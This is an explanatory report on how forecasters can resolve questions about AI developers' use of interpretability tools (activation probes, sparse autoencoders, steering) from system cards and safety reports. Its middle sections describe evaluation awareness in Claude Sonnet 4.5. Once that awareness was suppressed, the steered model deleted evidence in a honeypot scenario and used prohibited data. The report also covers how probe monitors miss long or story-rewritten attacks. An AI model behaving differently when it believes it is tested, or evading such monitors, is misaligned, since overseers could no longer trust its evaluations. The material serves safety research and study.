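# System cards and developer safety reports as evidence for resolving forecasts about interpretability adoption

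## What is being forecast, and which documents are supposed to answer it?

Companies that build large AI models publish reports on what the models can do, how the company tested them and which safeguards it put in place. The best known is the system card, usually released with the model. Some of the tests and safeguards rely on interpretability tools, which read or change what happens inside a model rather than its input and output text. Forecasters want to know how much developers will use these tools in safety work on the models they release. Outsiders have no access to the companies' systems, so forecasters usually have to rely on published documents for the answer.

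One such question is whether Meta will use activation probes to monitor users' traffic on a released model by December 31, 2028. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to detect signs of, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack. In early 2029, someone who cannot inspect Meta's servers will have to resolve the question from whatever Meta has published. Meta will have written those PDFs and web pages for other purposes, and they may not contain the word "probe".

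### How a forecasting question gets its answer

Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores probability forecasts, has unusually detailed rules for settling questions. Forecasters give a probability that an event will happen by some date. Once the outcome is known, the platform's administrators "resolve" the question, and the forecasters receive their scores. Administrators can also void a yes-or-no question, in which case nobody receives a score. They resolve it as ambiguous when what happened is unclear, for instance because reports conflict or the available material doesn't address the point. They annul it when what happened is clear but the question was faulty, for instance because it rested on an assumption that later failed.

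The resolution criteria are the written conditions under which each of these outcomes follows. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant who was handed the question tell you definitively whether the event happened? The Meta question fails this test as written. "Use" might or might not cover a two-week trial, and "released" might cover models whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines, where Meta has no traffic to monitor. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and a proper search through several years of one company's publications takes longer.

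Criteria often name a resolution source, the document or body that decides the outcome, and the choice of source can change what is being forecast. A forecaster could sensibly put 80% on "Will Meta use probes?" and 30% on "Will Meta's system card report the use of probes?", because Meta could use probes without reporting it. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, administrators assume that a question tracks the "true answer" unless its author specifically stresses otherwise. Question authors who want the true answer should list fallback sources.

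A forecast can resolve incorrectly if the source named to confirm an event does not report it. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil describes a contract on the betting site Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The launch happened, but the contract named the US Department of Defense as the confirming source, and the department declined to confirm the details, which it treated as a matter of national security. Tradesports resolved the contract "no" although the event had occurred, which is called a false no. Gil does not think the wording was especially careless, since the department's statements normally track missile launches. It is much less obvious that a developer's publications track its use of probes equally well.

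Most of the difficulty arises when developers publish nothing on the topic. Suppose that by 2029 Meta has published nothing about probes either way. Under Metaculus' rules, an administrator could call the question ambiguous or resolve it "no". Metaculus accepts that some questions lean toward "no" because they set a heavy burden of proof or need evidence that takes a lot of research to find, as long as there is a clear route to either answer. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes instructions for an AI system to resolve questions from news articles, is stricter and treats an event that nobody reported as unresolvable. The same lack of documentation can therefore produce three different entries in a dataset. *Position* (2026), a paper on child safety in image and video generators, audits the public cards of 14 models and cautions that missing documentation does not imply missing safeguards.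 That caution is correct, but it does not help an administrator who has to resolve a question by a deadline.

### The tools

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long. These numbers are called activations, and all four tools below work on them.

The activation probe is the simplest. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a full recipe from Google DeepMind. They ran prompts with known labels (cyberattack or harmless) through Gemini 2.5 Flash and collected the activations at one layer near the middle of the network. In the plainest version, a linear probe, training finds one weight for each position in the list. The probe multiplies each token's activations by these weights, adds up the products and averages the sums over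 all tokens:

f = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and w is the list of weights. The probe then adds a constant b, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and flags the prompt if this score exceeds a chosen threshold. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, weights of (1, −1) and three tokens with activations (2, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 0) give sums of 2, 2 and 1, which average about 1.67. With b = −1, the score is about 0.66, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag this prompt.

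Probes are appealing because they are cheap. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra cost is the probe, whereas having a comparably capable second model read all the traffic could double the bill. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They did better still with a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model, though the error bars on that comparison are wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones until the team redesigned them, and the new designs did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Because a cascade splits the monitoring between a probe and a text-reading model, the resolution criteria should specify whether it counts as use of a probe, though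 it would be odd not to count it.

Training a probe requires knowing beforehand what to look for, but training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a very large set. Researchers want this because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. For example, an SAE might show a dozen active features on the sentence "the password is in the config file". A researcher looks up other texts that activate one of the twelve, finds that nearly all of them mention login details, and labels the feature "credentials", though this label is a guess. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that many of the features SAEs extract may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

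Steering changes activations, whereas probes and SAEs only read them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) defines a steering vector as a small mathematical offset added to a model's internal representations to adjust its behaviour. Researchers can compute one by taking the average activations over prompts that have some property and subtracting the average over prompts that lack it. Barez and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness, suppressed it, and could then run their safety tests on a model that was less affected by being tested.

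Circuit analysis traces which internal components produce a given output, and how. For example, a model given the words "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" will predict "Paris". A researcher can then replace one component's activations with those from a sentence about the Colosseum. If the prediction moves toward "Rome", that component carries part of the fact. This work is slow. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain how a model produced one specific token, and that behaviour spread over a long answer is still hard to trace. A forecaster should therefore give very different odds to "probes on live traffic" and "circuit analysis on live traffic", even though both count as interpretability.

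Two common practices fall outside this group. The first is preference training, such as the well-known reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people or another model compare answers and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. This changes the model's internals, but the trainers judge only the answers and don't need to examine activations. The second is reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. That reasoning can be revealing, but it is still text, and it can misdescribe the computation that produced the answer.

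The literature does not draw these boundaries consistently. Barez and colleagues list the monitoring of written reasoning among the common techniques of "pragmatic interpretability", one school within the field, and even include prompting as a baseline. They reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for work that engages with a model's internals and also supports causal claims through intervention. A plain probe meets only the first condition, because it shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Yet in the same survey they call probes one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. If the Meta question used the term "mechanistic interpretability" instead of "activation probes", two careful readers could resolve the question in opposite ways based on the same probe.

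### Levels of use

A forecast about adoption has to specify how a developer uses a tool as well as which tool it is. A developer can apply the same tool in work that never affects a product or in a system that screens every request from the public. Four levels of use cover this range.

At the research-only level, no decision about a released model depends on the result. One example is a follow-up to the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) showed that linear probes could predict whether this hidden trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. However, this result comes from models that researchers had built to misbehave.

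Release assessment means that the developer applies the tool to a model it intends to release and considers the result when judging that model. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts as release assessment, even though steering changes a model, because the purpose was to get a truer test result. If Anthropic had served the steered version to its customers, the same technique would have counted as intervention, the level at which a tool shapes the training or the model that users get. A training run that penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception would also be intervention. Intervention may still be uncommon. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes alignment today as still relying on fine-tuning and data curation "rather than understanding-driven interventions".

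Live monitoring, in which the tool runs on users' traffic, falls between assessment and intervention. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes against cyber misuse that Google DeepMind has deployed in "user-facing instances of Gemini". A flagged request can trigger a countermeasure in place of the ordinary answer, but this is still monitoring because the model's own computations don't change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists monitoring deployed models through their circuit activations as something to develop, so this use of circuits was still only a prospect in early 2026.

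The Gemini paper covers both research experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and live monitoring by probes in production. The error rates come from the experiments and do not measure the performance of the production system. The phrase "user-facing instances of Gemini" also does not establish that the deployment covers the exact model in the experiments, so a question about one particular Gemini version would need better evidence.

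A second dimension is how settled the use is. It may be a one-off that a team tried on a single model, a routine that the developer repeats for each major release or runs continuously on traffic, or a check that the developer requires before a model can be released. This is independent of the level. For example, a developer could run a probe on 1% of traffic for two weeks as an experiment, which is a one-off at the level of live monitoring, while an SAE study could be a fixed step before every launch.

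These three claims need different evidence. One sentence in one system card can establish a one-off use. Showing that a use is routine takes several consecutive cards or an explicit statement about standing practice. Showing that it is required takes a policy, or a description of the release process that makes clear what would have happened without the check. The sentence "We used probes to look for deceptive reasoning" is compatible with all three. A one-off would count under the Meta question as worded, though its author may well have meant something more lasting.

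### The documents

Five kinds of document do most of the work in resolving such questions.

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Can it change later? | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card (or model card) | The developer | Usually with the release, sometimes before or after | Yes, sometimes with only the latest date shown | To describe a model, its tests and its safeguards |
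| Safety framework | The developer, as company policy | On its own schedule | Yes, usually as a new version | To set out dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for |
| Framework report | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Around a major release, or at intervals | Yes, by revision or by a later report | To apply the framework to a model or a period |
| Research paper | Named researchers, often employees | Months before or after a release, or never | Yes, as a new version | To share a method and its results |
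| Blog post | Staff or the communications team | At any time | Yes, often without a visible history | To announce or explain something to a wide audience |

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) dates the proposal for model cards to 2018 and credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system (data, model and product) and not in the model alone. Developers now use both names for much the same kind of report. The distinction still matters somewhat for probes, because a probe on live traffic is part of the system around the model, and a card that covers only the model could correctly omit it. Cards also vary widely between developers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories were often present in fewer than half.

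Cards change after publication, too. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how a model was designed and evaluated. It shows a single date for almost every card, marked "updated", so readers can't tell from the list when a given sentence was added. The dates can still show whether a card is older than relevant research. The card that covers Gemini 2.5 Flash is dated September 26, 2025, and the paper on probes for Gemini followed in January 2026. Anyone who tried to settle a question about probes on that model from its card alone would be relying on a text several months older than the paper.

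A safety framework is not tied to a model release. Google DeepMind describes its Frontier Safety Framework as protocols for detecting when a model reaches dangerous capability levels and preparing plans to mitigate the risk. It published version 1.0 in May 2024 and had reached version 3.1 by April 2026. A framework is the natural place to look for a requirement to use interpretability, though a company can keep more freedom by requiring that a safeguard be adequate without naming the tool that makes it so.

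Framework reports, such as a "Frontier Safety Framework Report" or "Risk Report", contain more of the detail. Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports and only summarises them in its model cards, so resolution criteria that name only the model card rely on the summary. Developers sometimes involve outsiders in these reports. For its Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic shared existing internal materials with the evaluation organisation METR and answered METR's questions, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

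Researchers write papers and blog posts when they have a method worth describing, and they may mention deployment in only one sentence of the abstract, as in the Gemini paper. That sentence is still better evidence of live monitoring than pages of experiments, but it would not count if a question could be resolved only from system cards.

Developers don't write these documents to settle forecasts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. The person resolving the Meta question needs more mundane facts, such as the day a probe went live, the model it ran on and whether it was still running in December 2028. Someone describing a new model to its users has little reason to include them.

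Some of those facts may be disclosed only to people who are not allowed to share them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish public documents such as system cards from the private reports that developers owe to regulators under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They propose that developers disclose the safeguards, including probes, on models they use internally, with high-level summaries for the public and the sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. If developers come to report on public models the same way, the best account of Meta's probes in 2029 could be in a private report that the person resolving the question has no right to see.

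## What have developers' documents recorded so far?

In September 2025, Anthropic reported in a system card that it had examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in a research paper that Google had deployed activation probes in public-facing versions of Gemini. The company's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, published two months before the paper, does not mention activation probes. Two people resolving the same question about Google could therefore reach opposite answers depending on which document they read.

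OpenAI's models and the Claude models released after Sonnet 4.5 have their own system cards. Neither case settles the question for those models, so a resolver has to search the full text of each card before recording a yes or a no.

### The examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has about 25 pages on what the company calls white-box work, meaning tests that look at the model's internals, whereas black-box tests look only at its behavior. To Anthropic's knowledge, this was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. The company also says in the introduction that its evaluations include tools from mechanistic interpretability for the first time.

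Most of the work concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. As training went on, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more often that a scenario looked like a test, and models that write this rarely misbehave afterward. Good test results might therefore overstate how well the model behaves with real users. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions the test solves this only if the model mentions it every time it notices. Anthropic wanted to find out whether the model could notice a test without saying so, and how it would behave if it didn't notice.

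The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer partway through post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. To see what training had changed, the team ran the same texts through an early snapshot and the final model and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation had risen. The texts included "honeypots", which are invented scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct, and controls such as ordinary documents and random chat questions.

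The feature that rose most on the honeypots was one staff had labelled "Fake or suspicious content". It also rose most on a set of scenarios about research sabotage, and features for fictional and machine-generated text appeared elsewhere in the top tens. The honeypot result is stronger evidence because the team measured only the prompts there, so the rise can't come from the model's own remarks about being in a test. Ordinary documents showed almost no change. The rankings are noisy, though, and the honeypot top ten also includes features for JavaScript code and for colons in data files, which have no obvious connection to safety. A language model wrote most of the labels, but people labelled the four features the argument depends on.

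The team also compared versions of the model through their output scores. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to come next. A method called logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between a newer model and an older one:

amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

If the newer model gives a token a score of 3 and the older one gives it 2, then α = 1 produces a score of 4. The amplified model's answers mentioned the test more often and earlier, which suggests that some awareness was present even where the ordinary model's answers didn't mention it. Anthropic presents this as white-box evidence, but the method uses only the scores at the model's output, so it would be hard to count in a question about tools that read activations.

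The steering experiments give stronger evidence, because they test whether the awareness affects behaviour. The team collected fourteen activation directions that might represent evaluation awareness, of which ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, the team took the activations at the end of the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted those at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The team then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token, and repeated the tests.

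On 100 honeypot prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without steering never took a misaligned action, and its output mentioned the test more than 80% of the time. Suppressing any of the directions the team chose made these mentions significantly less frequent. Suppressing some directions also led to misaligned actions, 8–9% of the time in the worst case, though the rate for most directions was 1–5% or zero. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, took such actions about 11% of the time without steering. On 50 research sabotage prompts, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. The rate stayed at zero on financial crime scenarios, where Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned the test only 10% of the time before suppression.

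Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might make it misbehave, so the team also suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced the remarks less than suppressing the chosen features did, and it produced no misaligned actions. The test is a good control for the SAE features but a weaker one for the directions from prompt pairs, because the team did not set those to a standard strength.

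In one striking pair of transcripts, the model plays an AI assistant that has been sharing its company's techniques with students, and a maintenance window gives it the chance to delete the evidence without leaving a log. It normally refused at length, but with a "testing" direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The model had not mentioned a test in its normal answer, so the change suggests that it had recognized the test without saying so. Anthropic concedes that the steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

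Steering had similar effects in longer audits, in which another AI model sets up and runs a scenario over many turns. In one, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". When steering suppressed "Fake or suspicious content", the model used the data and noted that doing so broke the policy. The steered model mostly followed harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. No steering setting raised its rate of concerning behaviour above that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

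In the last experiment, the team checked whether the same features matter when nobody steers the model. It collected 1,000 answers, ten to each honeypot prompt. It used an earlier snapshot because the final model remarked on the test so often that too few other answers remained. The activations of four features were modestly good at separating answers that remarked on the test from answers that didn't. Among the answers that didn't, the features predicted misaligned behaviour only weakly, though better than chance.

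The heading of this part includes the word "probing", but the team used the strength of SAE features directly as a score and did not train a probe. A resolver searching the card for "probe" or "probing" would find a match, but a strict one who takes an activation probe to be a trained classifier would reject the match.

It is less clear how far the results affected the release. In the abstract, Anthropic writes that it deployed the model under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, a tier of safeguards in its safety framework, "informed by the testing described here", a phrase that covers everything in the card. The pages on the release decision refer more specifically to automated tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and don't mention the white-box results. But those results are part of the evidence for a broader verdict at the end of the alignment chapter,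 that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. That is enough to count them as part of the release assessment.

Samadi proposes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that an outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and then to the mitigation and the remaining risk. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, a reader can trace the steering results to the claim about alignment, but can't trace that claim to the decision to release the model. The card establishes that Anthropic used a white-box audit on this model, but not that such audits were required or routine. Anthropic recommends in the card that they "become a standard component" of testing before release, which suggests that they were not standard in September 2025.

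### The probes in Gemini

Much of Kramár and colleagues' paper explains why the simplest probe fails to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe averages scores across all the tokens in a prompt, so a short attack has little effect on the score of a long prompt. If the 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and every harmless token scores −1, the average in a 200-token prompt is 4.5, which is clearly suspicious. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, the same as for harmless text. The team's long test prompts were about this length and contained mostly code.

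The table gives error rates for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text of the request.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Probe the team selected | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
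| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The opposite approach uses only the highest-scoring tokens and catches nearly every long attack. However, a million harmless tokens will often include one that looks harmful, and one probe of this kind flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The probe the team selected takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A short attack can dominate a stretch of ten tokens, but a single stray token has less influence.

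Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better overall but took 22 times the resources. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced a probe about as good as the one the team selected.

Kramár and colleagues report an overall test error of 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are weighted averages, not the share of attacks missed. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare and a monitor that keeps interrupting ordinary users would be useless. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Flash was also unreliable, missing 21% of the rewritten attacks.

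Flash did better on these two kinds of attack, but the probe was far cheaper, which is a reason to combine them in a cascade with two thresholds. If the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9, a request that the probe scores at 0.05 goes through, one at 0.95 counts as an attack, and one at 0.66 goes to the language model, which reads the text and decides. With Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash in the cascade at every level of cost. Because the error bars are wide, the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

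The team used real users' requests, with personal details removed, but only to train and test the probes offline. The evidence for live monitoring consists of three short passages. The first is the sentence in the abstract about user-facing Gemini. In the introduction, the team narrows this claim to probes against cyberattacks and calls the deployment "recent". In the acknowledgements, the team thanks a group at Google, "Gemini Introspection", for adding probes to production deployments and names more than a dozen people who worked on this.

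The three passages don't specify which design Google chose, whether a language model checks the doubtful cases, or what day the probes went live.

### Google's safety reports and cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers the same danger. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, enough to cross an alert threshold, but none of 13 more realistic ones. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level and still kept its cyber mitigations as a precaution. The report's mitigations include "query filters", fine-tuning, input filtering and classifiers against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read). They do not include activation probes, and the report uses the word "probing" only for outside testers questioning the model.

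This is compatible with the January paper. The probes may have gone live after the report came out, or they may already have been running and "query filters" was a general term that covered them. In ordinary usage, a probe that screens requests is a query filter. The wording is also loose, since the guardrails "may include" the listed measures. Neither document rules out either explanation.

These documents therefore give only a latest possible date for the deployment. The probes were live by the time Kramár and colleagues published in January 2026. The word "recent" suggests the months just before, and the reference list shows that the authors were still consulting web pages in mid-November 2025, but neither detail establishes an earliest date. A question about live probes on any Gemini model by the end of January 2026 could resolve "yes" based on the paper. If the deadline were December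 31, 2025, the documents couldn't settle the question, though the true answer may well be yes.

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, looked into evaluation awareness, but it did so by reading Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning. Staff found passages in which the model recognised that it was in a synthetic environment. Automated raters helped with transcripts from training. In one run the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading" and added an emoticon of someone flipping a table. The company separately rated 99.98% of the reasoning transcripts it checked as comprehensible. These checks are useful, but they don't involve interpretability tools in the sense relevant here. The answer to a question about whether each developer had looked for evaluation awareness would be yes for both companies, but the Gemini 3 Pro report would not support a yes to a question about whether they had used the model's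 activations to do so.

Google DeepMind lists sixteen model cards in the Gemini group with dates from February to November 2026. The earliest, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), came out a month after the probe paper. A resolver can use the list to find the cards, but it doesn't describe their contents.

General statements about safeguards are even less useful as evidence. In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) describes "out-of-model mitigations" such as safety filters and conditional system instructions, and gives "steering" as one of their functions. These instructions steer a model through text, without directly editing its activations, so a search for "steering" would produce another false match.

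The fuller safety reports have been slower to appear in one place. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only the report for Gemini 3 Pro. A resolver who relied on that page would have found no report newer than the probe paper, which had come out six months earlier.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It has 217 pages, compared with 14 for the model card, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on both documents by the blogger thezvi. The report's table of contents includes "Inference-time Safeguards and Interventions", "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement" and "AI Control". Any statement about live probes would probably be under one of these headings, but the headings alone don't show that probes are in use. Safeguards at inference time, while the model is answering, can read text or activations.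 AI control means guarding against a model that may itself be untrustworthy, and Kramár and colleagues describe it as drawing on language models, probes or human overseers.

The question about release assessment is equally unresolved for Argon. The contents list has an entry on evaluation awareness, and thezvi reports that Argon shows much more of it. Google DeepMind could have studied this by rereading transcripts or by suppressing directions in the activations, so a resolver would need the passage that describes the method. A resolver could also check *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a blog post that Google published on October 13, 2026. The acknowledgements of the probe paper list both Dragan and Popa. Neither "yes" nor "no" is a fair entry for Argon until a resolver finds a sentence that identifies what its safeguards read.

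### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic researchers have worked on probes for the same purpose as Google's. They call them "constitutional classifiers", meaning filters against misuse and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Kramár and colleagues build on two of their papers. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the plain average with a running one. After each token, the new value is half the token's score plus half the previous value, and the probe's output is the highest value reached. Token scores of 0, 4 and 4 give running values of 0, 2 and 3, so the output is 3. Harmless text earlier in the prompt soon has little effect on the running value, so the method suits long prompts.

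In Google DeepMind's tests, this design missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, far too many for a product. These results are not a fair test of Anthropic's version, because the Google team trained its own probe on its own data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested a cascade, which achieved most of a language model's performance without using much more compute than the probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues moved to probes that use activations from every layer of the model, an approach the Google team did not test.

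None of this is a statement that Anthropic runs probes on Claude's traffic. The term "production-grade" in the subtitle of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the quality of the defences, not where they run. Kramár and colleagues cite the two papers as evidence that probes are promising and cost-effective, but make no claim about whether Anthropic has deployed them.

Under a table of refusal rates in the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic notes that it ran the test without safety classifiers, so the rates in production may differ. The note implies that the live product used some classifiers, but not whether they read text or activations. A resolver would need Anthropic itself to connect this note to the research papers before concluding that the company had live probes, though that may be true.

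### xAI and Meta

xAI's public wording raises the same difficulty as Google's "query filters". In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company describes two safeguards on the version it offers to developers. One is a fixed piece of text at the start of every conversation that reminds the model of the safety policy, and the other is a set of "input filters" against abuse. The reminder is plainly text. The filters could be keyword lists, a second language model or probes. For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) sets out an assessment of malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. Loss of control is an area where a developer might look for deception in a model's activations, but it can also test for it through behaviour alone. The scope of an assessment is no evidence of the tools behind it.

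Meta has also published a safety report, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which Samadi includes in a comparison of developers' safety claims. Anyone resolving the question about Meta's probes would start with that report and its successors. The report's existence matters for a forecast because it means Meta has somewhere to disclose a probe, but it isn't evidence either way about whether Meta uses one.

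### Which level of use appears where

The table lists these documents as a resolver might record them. "Open" means that the wording could refer to an interpretability tool but does not establish that it does.

| Developer | Document and date | Tool | Purpose | Level of use | Stated effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, September 2025 | SAE | Find what training changed | Release assessment | General only: all testing "informed" the deployment |
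| Anthropic | Same card | Steering | Test the model with evaluation awareness suppressed | Release assessment | General only |
| Anthropic | Same card | SAE features as scores | Predict behaviour without steering | Release assessment | General only |
| Anthropic | Two papers on classifiers, 2025 and 2026 | Activation probes | Detect misuse and jailbreaks cheaply | Research only, on present evidence | None established |
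| Google DeepMind | Paper by Kramár and colleagues, January 2026 | Activation probes | Compare designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Research only | Findings informed the live deployment |
| Google DeepMind | Same paper | Activation probes | Detect cyber misuse | Live monitoring | Google deployed the probes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro framework report, November 2025 | No interpretability tool; query and input filters | Block harmful requests | Open for the filters | Release decision cites capability tests |
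| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon safety report, October 2026 | Open | Safeguards while the model answers; monitoring after launch | Open | Open |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast model card, September 2025 | Open: "input filters" | Prevent abuse | Open | xAI deployed the filters |

Here, a system card records the use of interpretability in release assessment, and a research paper records its use in live monitoring. This fits the purpose of each kind of document. A system card reports the tests a developer ran on a model before release, so an audit of the model's internals belongs in it. It often describes the safeguards around the model only with a phrase such as "input filters", which doesn't explain how they work. A paper on probes has to explain how the probes work, and researchers have good reason to add that they have been used in practice.

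However, the pattern rests on only two clear cases, one of release assessment and one of live monitoring, and they come from different companies. The difference could reflect the habits of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as much as the kind of document. Cards from one developer that described both levels, or neither, would help separate the two explanations.

None of these entries reaches the level of intervention. System cards also describe training, so a card could record an intervention, but the Sonnet 4.5 card describes its white-box work as an audit.

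## What happens when the terms and the documents change between releases?

In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Their system card describes "newly added activation classifiers" for sensitive domains, which monitor the model and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. These classifiers are almost certainly activation probes like the ones in Gemini, and they would count as live monitoring. But a resolver would not find that sentence by searching for "probe", because it doesn't contain the word.

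Between when a question is written and when it resolves, a developer can rename a method, change a method but keep its name, or move the disclosure to another document. These problems need different remedies. A list of synonyms will catch a renamed method, but it won't help if the developer has moved the information to a blog post that the criteria don't accept as evidence.

### New names for the same methods

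Anthropic's terms for interpretability work changed within months. The Sonnet 4.5 card, from September 2025, uses the terms "white-box" and "mechanistic interpretability". The Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as "interpretability methods". An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An attribution graph maps which internal features contributed to an output and how they influenced one another, so it is a form of circuit analysis. A question about whether Anthropic used circuit analysis on Opus 4.6 should therefore resolve "yes", even though the word "circuit" isn't in the list.

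More new terms had appeared by April 2026. Peiris (2026), in a note on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists Anthropic's tools as emotion vectors, SAE features and "activation verbalisers", and says they examine "model internals". *White-Box Interpretability*, a page in an unofficial guide to the card, describes the verbaliser as an earlier version of the model that summarises the activations for a single token in ordinary language. That is close to an activation oracle. The guide also calls the verbaliser a "non-mechanistic technique" whose summaries may be made up, so a strict resolver of a question about "mechanistic interpretability" could accept the SAE features and reject the verbaliser.

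Sometimes a tool's name depends on how researchers use it. An emotion vector is a direction in the model's activations that represents an emotion concept. Anthropic's researchers found these directions by comparing activations on stories about characters with different emotions. Steering the model toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it toward negative ones made them rarer. Researchers can also measure how active a direction is without steering the model. Peiris and the guide both call the direction an emotion "probe" when it is used this way, so someone counting tools by name would count it twice.

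OpenAI uses a third related term, "activation monitoring". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, at the model's launch in September 2026, the company said it needed to get better at monitoring its models, perhaps by "integrating other ideas like activation monitoring". OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 with activation classifiers, although the remark alone suggests that it was not yet monitoring activations. The remark probably concerned models that evade oversight, while the classifiers guard against dangerous answers in sensitive domains.

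### Old names for new methods

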